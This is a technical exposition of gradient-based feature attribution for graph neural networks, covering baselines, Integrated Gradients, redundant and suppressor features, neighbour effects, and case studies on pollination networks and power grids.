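Under a zero baseline, an absent word always scores zero, because $X_{ij}-X'_{ij}$ is zero regardless of the gradient. Suppose a network identifies theoretical papers by the absence of the word "experiment", with output $f = 1 - x$, where $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a paper without the word, the output is 1 and the raw gradient is −1, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are both 0. Completeness still holds, since the output at the baseline is also 1. The scores measure only the change from the baseline output, which already includes the effect of the missing word.

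If a Cora paper contains 20 words, at most 20 of the 1,433 cells in its row can have a non-zero score, which makes the map much easier to read than the raw gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that giving missing features no credit is part of the definition of a baseline. But this means the scores can't show that a word's absence indicates the paper's subject.

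With an all-one baseline, absent words can receive nonzero scores. In the "experiment" example, the absent word scores $(0-1)\times(-1) = 1$. But words that are present score zero, and the baseline represents a paper that contains the entire vocabulary. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses an all-zero baseline to score removals and an all-one baseline to score additions, in order to find which words or links to change to make a network misclassify a node.

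Using each word's average frequency as the baseline gives scores to both present and absent words. If a word occurs in 1% of papers, the difference from the baseline is 0.99 where it is present and −0.01 where it is absent. If the slopes are equal, an absent word's score is about a hundredth the size of a present word's.

### The inputs along the way

On the line between the baseline and a Cora paper, every word in the paper has a value between 0 and 1. Real papers have only 0s and 1s, so training never required the network to give sensible outputs at these points. Dividing each row by its sum doesn't solve the problem, because every row in the training data then adds up to 1, while the row halfway along the line adds up to 1/2. For a molecule, the atom features at the halfway point are half their actual values and don't describe any real atom. Integrated Gradients gives the slopes at such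 points as much weight as those near the actual input.

Shapley values switch features from the baseline to their actual values one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the resulting combinations can be very different from anything in training and lead to artefacts. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and has the same weakness, though it passes through fewer such inputs.

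Any path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction gives scores that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also treat them alike but give different scores. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

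Simpson and colleagues replaced the straight line with a path through the graph. The path starts at a node as far as possible from the one being explained and follows the shortest paths between them. It takes on the features of each node it passes, so every feature list on the path occurs in the data. But consecutive nodes can have very different features, and multiplying a large difference by the slope at one end only roughly approximates the change in output.

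### The pollination-network study

Graph benchmarks give mixed results for the two methods. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, found that the two methods generally did best, while Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, found no clear winner among nine methods. An ecological study shows that results can also depend on what one does with the scores afterwards.

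*Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Spipoll, a French programme in which volunteers photograph the insects that visit a flower during 20 minutes. The nodes are observation sessions and insects, and each link joins a session to an insect seen in it. A graph neural network predicts the probability of every link from the observed links and each session's covariates, such as temperature and land use. To find out which covariates raise or lower connectivity, the average of these probabilities, Anakok and colleagues scored each covariate for each session and then averaged the scores over the sessions.

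They tested this procedure on simulated networks for which they knew the answer. Setting 1.A has 1,000 nodes in place of sessions and 100 in place of insects. Three covariates make links more likely, three make them less likely, and 50 are noise. All are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting 1.B has two informative covariates, one noise covariate and two groups of sessions, and the same covariate can raise connectivity in one group and lower it in the other. Setting 2.A has the same covariates as 1.A but imitates how the volunteers observe insects. Each volunteer picks one of 83 plants at random, and the covariates determine how likely the volunteer is to see the insects that visit it.

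Anakok and colleagues simulated each setting 30 times. They used the smoothed gradient from SmoothGrad, both alone and in gradient times input. The table gives the share of positive and negative effects whose sign each method recovered, and the AUC. The AUC is the chance that an informative covariate has a larger absolute score than a noise covariate, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Setting | Measure | Smoothed gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
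|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Positive signs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.A | Negative signs | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 1.A | AUC | 0.879 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 1.B | Positive signs | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 1.B | Negative signs | 0.844 | 0.544 | 0.433 |
| 1.B | AUC | 0.267 | 0.608 | 0.733 |
| 2.A | Positive signs | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| 2.A | Negative signs | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| 2.A | AUC | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.795 |

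In 1.A, Integrated Gradients separated the informative covariates from the noise perfectly, but gave all of them a positive sign. Gradient times input got one of 90 negative signs right. The smoothed gradient got every sign right but was worse at separating informative covariates from noise. In 2.A, it usually gave noise covariates larger scores than informative ones.

No method recovered the signs reliably in 1.B, but the network itself may be partly the reason. It uses a session's covariates only after averaging them over the sessions that share an insect. If a covariate has opposite effects in two groups of similar size, the effects largely cancel in these averages, and the network had no input that identified the group.

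### Why averaging loses the sign

Let $s_{ij}$ be the slope for covariate $j$ of session $i$. The average of gradient times input over $n$ sessions splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i X_{ij}\,s_{ij} = \bar X_j\,\bar s_j + \mathrm{Cov}(X_{ij},\,s_{ij}),$$

where the bars are averages over sessions and the covariance measures whether the slope tends to be higher where the covariate is higher. The direction of the effect is in $\bar s_j$. But the simulated covariates are centred, meaning that their average $\bar X_j$ is close to zero, so the first part nearly vanishes. Only the covariance remains.

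If the slope were the same in every session, the covariance would also be zero and the sign of the average would be random, so about half of the negative effects would come out negative. In 1.A almost none did, so the covariance must have been positive for both kinds of covariate.

The network's formula suggests why. A session with more links has more influence on the output, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, so its slopes are steeper. For a covariate that raises connectivity, the sessions with many links are mostly those with high values. For one that lowers connectivity, they are mostly those with low values. Take two sessions, with values of −1 and +1, and let the slope be twice as steep in the one with more links:

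| Effect of the covariate | Slope at −1 | Slope at +1 | Average of value times slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises connectivity | 1 | 2 | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 |
| Lowers connectivity | −2 | −1 | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 |

Opposite effects get the same positive score. A noise covariate is unrelated to the number of links, so its average score stays near zero even if the network gives it some weight. This would explain the high AUC in 1.A, although Anakok and colleagues did not test this. It would also mean that the averaged score partly measures how the covariate relates to the links in the data, not only how the network uses it.

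The same algebra applies to Integrated Gradients, with the slope replaced by its average along the line from the baseline to the input, and the value replaced by its difference from the baseline. The paper does not give its baseline, but if it is zero or the covariate's mean, the first part is again close to zero. The individual scores still contain the direction. In the second row of the table they are 2 and −1, so they fall as the value rises, and a plot of scores against values would show this.

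For the real data of 26,267 sessions, Anakok and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank the covariates and the smoothed gradient to determine the sign of their effects. They averaged the scores separately for each of 83 kinds of plant. Of the 100 highest-ranked combinations of covariate and plant, 58 concerned the plant's identity and 28 concerned temperature. When they trained the network to ignore the observers' experience, the number concerning temperature rose to 42, and the estimated effect of green urban areas changed from positive to negative.

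They urge great caution with these results. In the simulation closest to the real data, with 83 groups and 50 noise covariates, Integrated Gradients had an AUC of 0.501. The signs also conflict for the plants *Viburnum* and *Prunus*, where temperature had a negative score from Integrated Gradients but a positive smoothed gradient in all 30 trained networks. Within one kind of plant, a covariate's average need not be near the baseline, so the first part of the formula matters again. The negative scores may mean only that people observed these plants on relatively cool days.

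## What a gradient shows when a node's features are correlated

The raw gradient gives the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed, but real data may contain no such change. In a molecule, each atom typically has one feature per chemical element, with a 1 for its own element and 0 for the others. For a carbon atom, the gradient includes the effect of raising the nitrogen feature while the carbon feature stays at 1, even though no atom is both carbon and nitrogen.

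Another way to measure a feature's effect on the output is to let the other features change with it as they usually do. For example, in a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ where $x_2$ rises by $b$ on average when $x_1$ rises by 1, the slope for $x_1$ is $w_1$ if $x_2$ stays fixed and $w_1 + b\,w_2$ if $x_2$ changes with $x_1$ as usual. With $w_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $b = 0.8$, these slopes are −1 and 0.6, which have opposite signs. The raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all use the slope with $x_2$ fixed.

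### Two words that always occur together

Suppose that "monte" and "carlo" occur in exactly the same Cora papers, so their features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. A linear model's score for a subject then depends on their two weights only through the sum. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all add 2 to the score of a paper with both words and 0 to the score of any other paper, so three models that differ only in these weights make the same predictions. But their gradient maps differ: the first assigns all the attribution to "monte", the second divides it equally, and the third makes "carlo" look like evidence against the subject. For a paper with both words, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same numbers as the raw gradient, because both features are 1.

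Each map is correct for its own model. A paper with "carlo" but not "monte" would get 0 from the first model, 1 from the second and −3 from the third, but the data contain no such paper. The two scores add up to 2 in all three maps, so the pair has a definite score even though how it is split between the words is arbitrary.

More than two features can be redundant in this way. For example, an atom's element features always add up to 1, so adding the same number to all their weights and subtracting it from the model's constant term changes their slopes without changing any prediction.

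Message passing does not remove the problem. If two words have equal columns in the feature table, the columns stay equal after averaging over neighbours, so the two words affect each hidden unit's input only through the sum of their weights. Different units can split that sum between the words differently, and the ReLU switches different units on at different nodes. "Monte" can therefore score higher than "carlo" at one node and lower at another.

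Redundancy also affects importance scores that don't use gradients. If only "carlo" or only "monte" is removed and the model is retrained, it predicts as well as before. This test therefore gives neither word any importance, although either one alone provides as much information as the pair. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, object that common scores mix a feature's own contribution with the effects of dependence and of interactions between features. They propose reporting the three parts separately.

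### How training divides the weight

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. In a linear model, this slope is the feature's value times the slope of the error with respect to the output. Since "monte" and "carlo" always have the same value, their weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

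If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1) and their sum has to reach 2, both rise by 0.9 and training ends at (1.2, 0.8). If they start at (−0.2, 0.2), training ends at (0.8, 1.2), which reverses the ranking of the words. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the general result that, in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the best-fitting weights closest to the starting weights. Weights of (5, −3) would require an initial difference of 8, so small random starting weights would not produce them.

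In a neural network, the two words' weights into each hidden unit also keep their initial difference. But the slopes in the map multiply this difference by the unit's output weight, which training changes. If the initial difference is 0.1 and the output weight grows from 0.5 to 3, that unit's contribution to the gap between the two words' scores grows from 0.05 to 0.3. The argument fails under dropout, a common technique that hides random features at each training step, because the network then sometimes receives one word without the other.

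Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Fitting the data pulls the sum of the two weights back up, but nothing restores their difference. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$w_1 - w_2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\big(w_1 - w_2\big)_{\text{start}}.$$

An equal division has the smallest sum of squares: 2 for (1, 1), compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). Given enough time, the weights become equal, at slightly less than 1 each, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.0005, it takes about 139,000 steps to halve the difference between them.

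Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but near-duplicates behave almost the same way. For two standardised features with correlation $r$ and a squared error, gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights at a rate proportional to $1+r$ and their difference at a rate proportional to $1-r$. At $r = 0.99$, the difference converges 199 times more slowly, so when the error in the sum has fallen to 1% of its initial size, the error in the difference is still at 98%. If training stops at this point, the model predicts well, but the split of weight between the two features mostly comes from the random initialisation.

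Other penalties divide the weight differently. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), so it penalises them equally, though it rules out (5, −3). When features are correlated but not identical, it tends to keep one and drop the rest. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights, which spreads the weight over correlated features. In their gene simulation, Chen and colleagues found that interventional Shapley values recovered more of the relevant genes from an elastic net than from a lasso. Changing the penalty can therefore affect the scores in some of the same ways as changing the attribution method.

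Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can order every pair, stay the same when the model is retrained, and be correct for each model. Suppose that one trained model relies more on "monte" and another, equally good, relies more on "carlo". A ranking that orders every pair has to put one of the words first, so if it is the same for both models, it is wrong about one of them. The theorem concerns a feature's importance to a model as a whole, but the same argument works for the scores of a single prediction.

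Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They used Shapley-based scores, and most of their analysis concerns decision trees. They attribute the imbalance between redundant features in neural networks to the random starting weights. They propose averaging the scores of many trained models and reporting ties.

### A feature that cancels noise

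With redundant features, the map is arbitrary because many models are equally good. A suppressor gets a non-zero slope even when there is only one best model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show this with two features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

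where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. By itself, $x_2$ predicts the target no better than a coin flip. But it contains information about the noise in $x_1$. The best guess of $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and subtracting it gives

$$x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = z + \text{remaining noise}.$$

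The subtraction reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. The best weights are therefore proportional to $(1,\,-c\,s_1/s_2)$, and no other classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors on such data.

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the second weight is −1.01 times the first. Scaled to unit length, the weights are about (0.70, −0.71). A classifier using only $x_1$ is right 87% of the time, and adding $x_2$ raises this to 97%. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so $x_2$, which is unrelated to the target, gets a slightly higher absolute score than $x_1$, which contains all the information about the target.

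Which feature scores higher depends on the units. Recording $x_2$ in units half as large doubles its values and halves its weight. If both features are standardised, the suppressor's weight is $c\,s_1/\sqrt{1+s_1^2}$ times the other weight in absolute value, which is always less than 1 and here is 0.53. Wilming and colleagues give a second example, with $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$. The suppressor's weight there is about 0.90 and the other feature's is about 0.44, so the suppressor looks twice as important. Standardising the features reduces that ratio to 0.57. In this model, a suppressor can rank first only because of its scale, but its score is non-zero in any units.

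The score for $x_2$ is zero if $x_1$ changes with $x_2$ as it does in the data. When $x_2$ rises by 1, $x_1$ rises by 1.01 on average, so the output changes by $-0.71 + 1.01 \times 0.70 \approx 0$. Activation patterns, which use each feature's covariance with the output, give $x_2$ a score of zero for the same reason.

In a graph neural network, averaging over neighbours leaves the suppressor's relative weight unchanged if the noise at different nodes is independent. Averaging over $n$ nodes divides the variances of both noises, and their covariance, by $n$. So $c$ and $s_1/s_2$ stay the same, and so does the best ratio of the weights.

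Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient should fast before a blood glucose test for diabetes but eats breakfast anyway. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and what they eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have it. Consider a reading of 130. After a small breakfast with $C = 30$, one would expect about 97 without diabetes and 137 with it, so the probability of diabetes is 97%. After a large breakfast with $C = 100$, one would expect about 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%.

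The best model of the log-odds of diabetes is linear, with a slope of 0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for carbohydrate eaten at breakfast. The model uses carbohydrate only to correct the glucose reading, so the negative slope in the map does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

### The same feature under Integrated Gradients

Multiplying by the input does not solve the problem. The slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere, so averaging them along a path changes nothing:

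$$\mathrm{IG}_j = w_j\,(x_j - x'_j).$$

Wilming and colleagues print a different formula, with squared feature values, but it does not follow from their definition. They are still right that the suppressor gets a non-zero score unless its value equals the baseline. With a zero baseline, the score is $w_jx_j$, the same as gradient times input.

Suppose the target is +1 and the noise is −1.2 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$. The model receives $x_1 = -0.2$ and $x_2 = -1$. The scores are −0.14 for $x_1$ and 0.71 for $x_2$. Their sum is 0.57, so the model correctly predicts +1. According to the scores, the informative feature, $x_1$, is evidence against the correct answer, and the suppressor, $x_2$, provides all the evidence for it. Over all inputs, the average absolute score is 0.79 for $x_1$ and 0.40 for $x_2$.

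Interventional Shapley values equal gradient times input in this model, so they give the suppressor the same score. Observational Shapley values also give it a non-zero score, because adding $x_2$ when $x_1$ is known changes the prediction.

### Reactive power in a grid model

A study of electricity grids shows how correlated features affect a graph neural network. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grids*, wanted to test attribution methods on a problem with a known formula. They simulated 1,000 states of a standard test grid and trained networks to predict the active power at each node, which is the power that does useful work. The formula is

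$$P_i = \sum_{j} V_iV_j\big(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big),$$

where $V$ is a node's voltage magnitude, $\theta$ its voltage angle, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are properties of the line between nodes $i$ and $j$. The network also received each node's reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power does not appear in the formula, but its correlation with active power in the data is 0.722.

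Sadric and colleagues show individual results for only one node, node 16. There, Integrated Gradients gave voltage angle the highest score, and nearly all the credit went to the node itself and its direct neighbours. Both results match the formula. But when they combined the scores of all nodes, reactive power came first. Four other gradient methods and Shapley values also ranked it first, with voltage angle second and voltage magnitude close to zero.

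Node 16 can't be typical of the grid, because if voltage angle had a similar lead at most nodes, it would also lead in the combined scores. The combined scores are therefore better evidence of what the network relies on than node 16, which is weak evidence that the method recovers the physics.

Reactive power is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the target without being part of the formula. It is not a suppressor, since it is related to the target. The simulation added noise to the voltages and angles, so the formula no longer gives the exact active power, and a correlated measurement such as reactive power can improve the prediction. A high score for reactive power may therefore accurately reflect what the network uses and still be misleading about the physics. Sadric and colleagues similarly write that such a result is "not a failure of the explainer" but shows what the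 model has learned.

The agreement between six methods adds little evidence that the physical interpretation is right, because all six probe the same trained network and change features without preserving their correlations. In a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values give identical attributions if they use the same baseline.

The study's second dataset contains redundant features. The network uses it to predict whether a grid will survive a fault. Each node has three indicators for its type, one of which marks loads, the nodes that consume power. Each node also has a time constant, which is zero unless the node is an inverter, a device that feeds in renewable power. The time constant therefore identifies inverters, as the indicators do, and also distinguishes three kinds of inverter.

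All of the gradient methods ranked the load indicator first. But Sadric and colleagues also retrained the network with fewer node features, while keeping the features of the power lines:

| Node features | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| All nine | 0.97 |
| Time constant only | 0.95 |
| Three type indicators only | 0.90 |

The time constant alone is more useful than the three indicators together, yet the load indicator scores higher. The scores show how much one trained network relies on each of these features, which share information, not how much information each contains. Weight decay, with a strength of about $10^{-7}$, cannot have evened out this reliance, because over the roughly 600 training steps it would have shrunk an initial difference by less than a millionth.

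### Why a shuffled feature is an easy test

As a check, Sadric and colleagues added a dummy feature to their first dataset by randomly shuffling the values of reactive power across samples. They reasoned that a faithful method should give this feature a score of zero, and all of the methods scored it close to zero.

Shuffling keeps the feature's average and spread but destroys its relation to everything else, including the other features. In the two-feature model, shuffling $x_2$ makes $c$ zero, so the best weight, $-c\,s_1/s_2$, is also zero. The shuffled feature doesn't help prediction, so its slope in a well-trained network is close to zero. The check can reveal a method that assigns importance to pure noise, or a network that has fitted the noise. It can't show how a method scores a feature that is unrelated to the target but correlated with another feature.

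The simulation could easily have included a better test for suppression. The researchers generated the noise in the voltage angle themselves, so they could have given the network a copy of that noise as an extra feature. The copy would be unrelated to active power, but the network could subtract it from the measured angle. Adding a second, slightly noisy copy of the voltage angle would test how a method divides credit between redundant features.

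### Whether a suppressor is important

Haufe and colleagues would count a non-zero score for such a noise feature as a mistake, because their statistical association property rules out credit for features unrelated to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view, as its title indicates.

They base their case on how people use attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. A scientist may look for a nonexistent link between large breakfasts and a lower risk of diabetes. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, the weight alone doesn't show whether the model is using the attribute to discriminate or removing its influence from another feature.

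The counterargument is that the model does use the suppressor. The classifier is right 97% of the time with $x_2$ and 87% without it, so deletion tests would also count $x_2$ as important. On this view, a score should describe the model, and whether the feature is related to the target is a separate question. The loan applicant in Chen and colleagues' example needs a score of this kind.

Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to get a non-zero score if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. No method can satisfy both this rule and the statistical association property. If an input differs from the baseline only in $x_2$, the output also differs because the weight of $x_2$ is not zero. Their rule then requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, while the statistical association property requires zero.

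Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using" a feature means. In their simplest example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of the target $y$. The best model is $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. Its weight for $x_2$ is 1, but its output is statistically independent of $x_2$. They argue that even intervening on $x_2$ would leave the output unchanged.

That is true if the intervention takes place in the world, where $x_1$ responds to $x_2$, but false if someone changes only the number that the model receives. The same distinction applies to the glucose test. Eating one more unit of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 0.4, which adds $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ to the log-odds, but the model subtracts 0.16 for the carbohydrate, so the log-odds don't change. If a patient eats the same breakfast but reports one more unit, the log-odds fall by 0.16. The gradient therefore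 correctly predicts the effect of a false report or a faulty sensor, but not the effect of a change in diet.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what a score should measure. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. They object to treating a list of those features as a guide to the disease or as evidence that the model is sound.

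The association requirement also has a weakness when features interact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the target be their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so both would have to score zero under the requirement, even though together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at features one at a time is not enough when they interact, although their version of this example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature is associated with the product. This matters because Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions between genes among the purposes attribution should serve.

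*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model from its role in the population regression function, which is the best possible prediction from all the features. This distinction helps when features are redundant, because the arbitrary part of the attribution map comes from the fitted model. It does not settle the argument about suppressors, because the best possible prediction also uses $x_2$.

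An attribution map cannot show whether a highly scored feature is a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in images, which can score highly in two cases. If the watermark is more common in one class, a model may use it as a shortcut and fail on images without it. If it is equally common in both classes, the model may give it weight only to remove its effect on other pixels, and will not necessarily do worse on images without watermarks.

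Comparing each feature with the target in the data helps distinguish these cases. If a word has a large gradient in a model trained on Cora but is equally common in papers on all seven subjects, it is not a shortcut by itself. It could be a suppressor, part of an interaction, or a word whose weight is left over from random initialization. Telling a suppressor from an interaction also requires knowing how the features came to be related.

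## Correlation between the features of linked nodes

In a graph, a suppressor can belong to a different node from the one whose prediction it improves. As an illustration with made-up numbers, take an air-quality sensor next to a factory, linked to four sensors farther away. The sensor next to the factory reads

$$x_0 = z + \eta,$$

where $z$ is the factory's pollution, which the model has to predict, and $\eta$ is the effect of the weather, with variance 1. The other four are too far away to pick up the factory. Each reads $x_k = \eta + \varepsilon_k$, the same weather effect plus noise of its own, also with variance 1. The pollution, the weather and the separate noises are all independent.

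### A neighbour that cancels noise

Suppose the model has one weight for the node's own feature and another for its neighbours' average, $m$. Averaging four readings keeps the weather effect and divides the variance of the separate noises by 4, so $m$ has variance 1.25. Its covariance with $\eta$ is 1. The best linear guess of $\eta$ from $m$ is therefore $m/1.25 = 0.8m$, and subtracting it gives

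$$x_0 - 0.8\,m = z + (\eta - 0.8\,m).$$

Subtracting $0.8m$ reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.2, the lowest that subtracting any multiple of $m$ can achieve. The model therefore learns weights proportional to 1 and −0.8. Each neighbour's reading makes up a quarter of $m$, so the slope for that reading is −0.2. If $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is normally distributed, the subtraction raises accuracy from 84% to 99%.

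None of the four readings is related to $z$. As with the two-feature suppressor, the score is zero if the other features change as they do in the data. When one distant sensor rises by 1, the other four rise by 0.5 on average, so the output changes by $0.5 - 0.2 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0$.

Martin and Haufe trace suppressors to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, here the reading next to the factory, which depends on both pollution and weather. Pollution and weather are unrelated, but they become related once we know the reading. If it is high and the distant sensors rule out the weather, the factory is probably the cause.

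A map limited to the node's own features would show the slope of 1 but not that the model corrects this reading using the other four nodes' readings. Summing the feature's slopes over all five nodes gives $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, which makes the feature look weak.

With $n$ neighbours instead of four, each gets a slope of $-1/(n+1)$. As $n$ grows, the individual scores shrink toward zero and their total approaches −1. The total is exactly −1 if the neighbours have no noise of their own, as in the two-feature example of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, where the weights are 1 and −1.

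This kind of suppressor requires linked nodes to share something besides their labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that theoretical studies of homophily generally draw each node's features from its label alone, an assumption they consider unrealistic. In data generated this way, neighbours have no shared noise to cancel.

### One weight for a node and its neighbours

A graph convolutional layer first averages a node with its neighbours and then applies one weight to the result, so it cannot subtract the neighbours from the node. For the five sensors, the average contains only a fifth of $z$ but all of $\eta$. With a positive weight, scaled to 1 here, the result is worse than ignoring the neighbours:

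| Layer | Slope for the node | Slope for each neighbour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own feature only | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| One weight for the average of all five | 0.2 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Separate weights | 1 | −0.2 | 99% |

On the same data, one layer gives the neighbours a positive score and another gives them a negative score. Suppose instead that all five sensors measure the same $z$, each with independent noise of variance 1. The plain average is then the best combination, with 99% accuracy, and its map again gives 0.2 to every node. So the one-weight layer produces the same map whether the neighbours are as informative as the node itself or unrelated to the target.

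Making the averaging weights unequal doesn't solve this as long as they are all positive. *Revisiting Neighborhood Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2024) notes that the weights are positive in Kipf and Welling's network and in GIN, another popular design, and that both may perform poorly under heterophily. *DeCaf* (2024) observes that plain averaging diminishes a node's own effect when it has many neighbours. It suggests reserving a fixed share for the node and dividing the rest among the neighbours. In the sensor example, the best such share is 100%, which brings accuracy back only to 84%. Over two rounds, the ReLU can give a feature opposite signs at different nodes, but only by switching hidden units on and off.

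Other designs make subtraction easy. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) describes variants of the graph convolutional and graph attention networks that compute

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{ego}}\,h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,W_{\text{nbr}}\,h_j^{(\ell-1)}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$ but not the node itself. $W_{\text{ego}}$ and $W_{\text{nbr}}$ are separate tables of weights, so the same feature can count positively at the node and negatively at its neighbours. In FAGCN, the network proposed in *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), the coefficient of each link can itself be negative. A positive coefficient adds a neighbour's representation to the node's, while a negative one takes the difference. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) lists several more designs with signed links, including one that sets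 the sign by the cosine similarity of the two nodes.

A separate weight may help mainly by keeping a node's own features from being averaged away. *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) tested a network with a separate channel for the node itself on several graphs where links mostly join different classes. That network beat a graph convolutional network by roughly 8 to 29 percentage points. A network that ignored the links beat the graph convolutional network by roughly 8 to 33 points, so most of the gain probably came from the node's own channel. On such graphs, a graph convolutional network's map gives the neighbours credit that a more accurate model would not need to give.

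### Evidence spread over many neighbours

Under homophily, the same evidence often appears at many linked nodes. *Revisiting Neighborhood Aggregation* finds that if all links join nodes of the same class, the best weighting gives each neighbour the same weight as the node itself. If a node has 19 neighbours, it and each neighbour then get a twentieth of the total weight.

Suppose "neuron" has a slope of 1 for the averaged features and occurs in this paper and 15 of its neighbours, while "perceptron" has a slope of 3 but occurs in only one neighbour. With one round of averaging, gradient times input assigns a score of 0.05 to each occurrence of "neuron" and 0.15 to "perceptron". A list of the highest-scoring cells therefore starts with "perceptron", although "neuron" contributes 0.8 in total, more than five times as much. Deleting "neuron" from a single paper would change the output by only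 0.05.

The links determine how a word's score divides among the papers that contain it, so retraining the network doesn't change each paper's share. The split between "monte" and "carlo", however, depends on the random starting weights.

Summing a feature's scores over the nodes recovers its total contribution. For the raw gradient, the sum is the effect of raising the feature by the same amount at every node. If $S$ takes plain averages and there is no ReLU, the walk weights add up to 1, so the sum is the network's full slope for that feature. In the three-node example, the slopes for feature 1 are 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2.

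Summing the scores hides where the evidence is, and opposite signs cancel, as they did for the sensors. Keeping the node's own score separate from the neighbours' total avoids this cancellation. For the sensors, the two numbers are 1 and −0.8, so the reader can see the subtraction.

### Node scores from 2019

In 2019, Xie and Lu objected to treating linked nodes as separate samples, like a batch of unrelated pictures. Each node then gets scores only for its own features, which leaves out its neighbours' contributions. They added that even the node's own score is incomplete, because its features also reach the output by going to a neighbour and back.

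The Node Attribution Method (NAM) follows every route through the layers. Within a layer, it multiplies a node's features by the gradient and sums the products to get one contribution for the whole node. It then multiplies the contributions along each route and adds the results across routes. A second method, Node Importance Visualization (NIV), draws the neighbourhood with larger circles for nodes that contribute more and colours for their predicted classes. For paper 1358 in Cora, for example, neighbour 919 contributed most.

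The objection applies to looking at only one row of the attribution map. An ordinary backward pass through the whole network gives a row for every node and includes all the routes, so the gradient doesn't need to be corrected. NAM's products also differ from gradient times input because they include the hidden values as well as the features. In a network without biases, doubling all features doubles the class score but quadruples the product for a two-layer route, so NAM's scores can't generally add up to the output.

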